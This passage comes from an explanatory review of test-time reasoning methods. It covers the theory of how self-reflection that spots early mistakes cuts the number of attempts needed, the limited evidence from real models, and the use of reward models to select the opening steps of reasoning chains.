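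The number of attempts needed then depends on which step the generator identifies as wrong. If a problem has 20 steps, each with two equally likely options of which only one is right, a single attempt has about a one in a million chance of success. If the generator always identifies the first wrong step and never takes it again, each failure rules out one of the 20 wrong turnings off the correct path, along with everything that could follow from it, so the generator needs at most 21 attempts.

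Suppose the generator identifies mistakes only in the second half of its attempts until it has ruled out every possible ending. Wolf and colleagues prove that after a wrong first step, it would have to eliminate so many endings that its chance of choosing the right first step would stay at 50% for the first 1,023 attempts, no better than with independent samples.

The general result allows for imperfect reflection. Let n be the number of steps and W the largest number of options at each. After a mistake has recurred m times, the generator finds it with probability at least p. It gives the right next step a probability of at least γ, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed is at most:

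- nWm + (nW / pη) × log(1/γ) + (1/p²) × log(1/δ)

This grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the number of independent samples can grow exponentially. If the generator identifies errors a few steps late, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the delay. Approving steps is riskier than rejecting them in this model, because raising the probability of a wrong step always lowers the chance of success.

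Evidence that real models behave this way is limited. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could often find a single planted error in short arithmetic and equation problems, though it sometimes identified the error late. On AIME 2025, the researchers cut a 1.5B reasoning model's chains about every 1,000 tokens and measured how often the model succeeded when continuing from each cut. Success rates mostly rose along chains that ended correctly and stayed low and erratic along the others. Most self-corrections changed the success rate only slightly, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

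The theory also assumes that the generator never resumes from a point it has already rejected. Real models do return to such points, and Wolf and colleagues found that the resulting loops caused many of the failed chains.

The theory compares reflection with samples that get no feedback and does not cover guided search. A PRM that recognised the first wrong step could remove the same dead ends, and Wolf and colleagues build on an earlier analysis in which an explicit tree search that deletes failed branches also achieves an exponential saving. In theory, the advantage therefore goes to whichever model finds early mistakes more reliably, whether that is the generator or the verifier. The theory also counts attempts instead of time, and the attempts within one chain must run one after another.

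### Selecting openings, then letting the model think

If early mistakes do the most harm, a verifier could check only the start of a chain and let the generator finish unchecked. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step of a long chain has a disproportionate effect on the final answer in both the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, even though these models can correct themselves. Their method samples many first steps, scores them with a reward model, and continues only the high-scoring ones. It cut inference compute by up to 70% without lowering accuracy.

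A made-up example shows where such a saving comes from. Sixty-four complete chains of 10,000 tokens take 640,000 tokens. Writing 64 openings of 500 tokens and finishing only the best 16 takes 184,000, which is 71% less. The reward model makes only one selection, so its errors can't build up over many steps, but a good opening it rejects is never finished.

Several such combinations, including R1 with voting, s1 with REBASE and value-guided search over blocks, have been published in enough detail for others to reproduce. Much less is known about some commercial systems. OpenAI described the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, as large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the details. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, other teams tried to reproduce o1 by guessing at its method, using MCTS or several cooperating models. R1 later matched o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8% to 79.2%)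 after its developers had given up on tree search. A hidden tree search is therefore not needed to explain o1's results, though OpenAI may still have used one.
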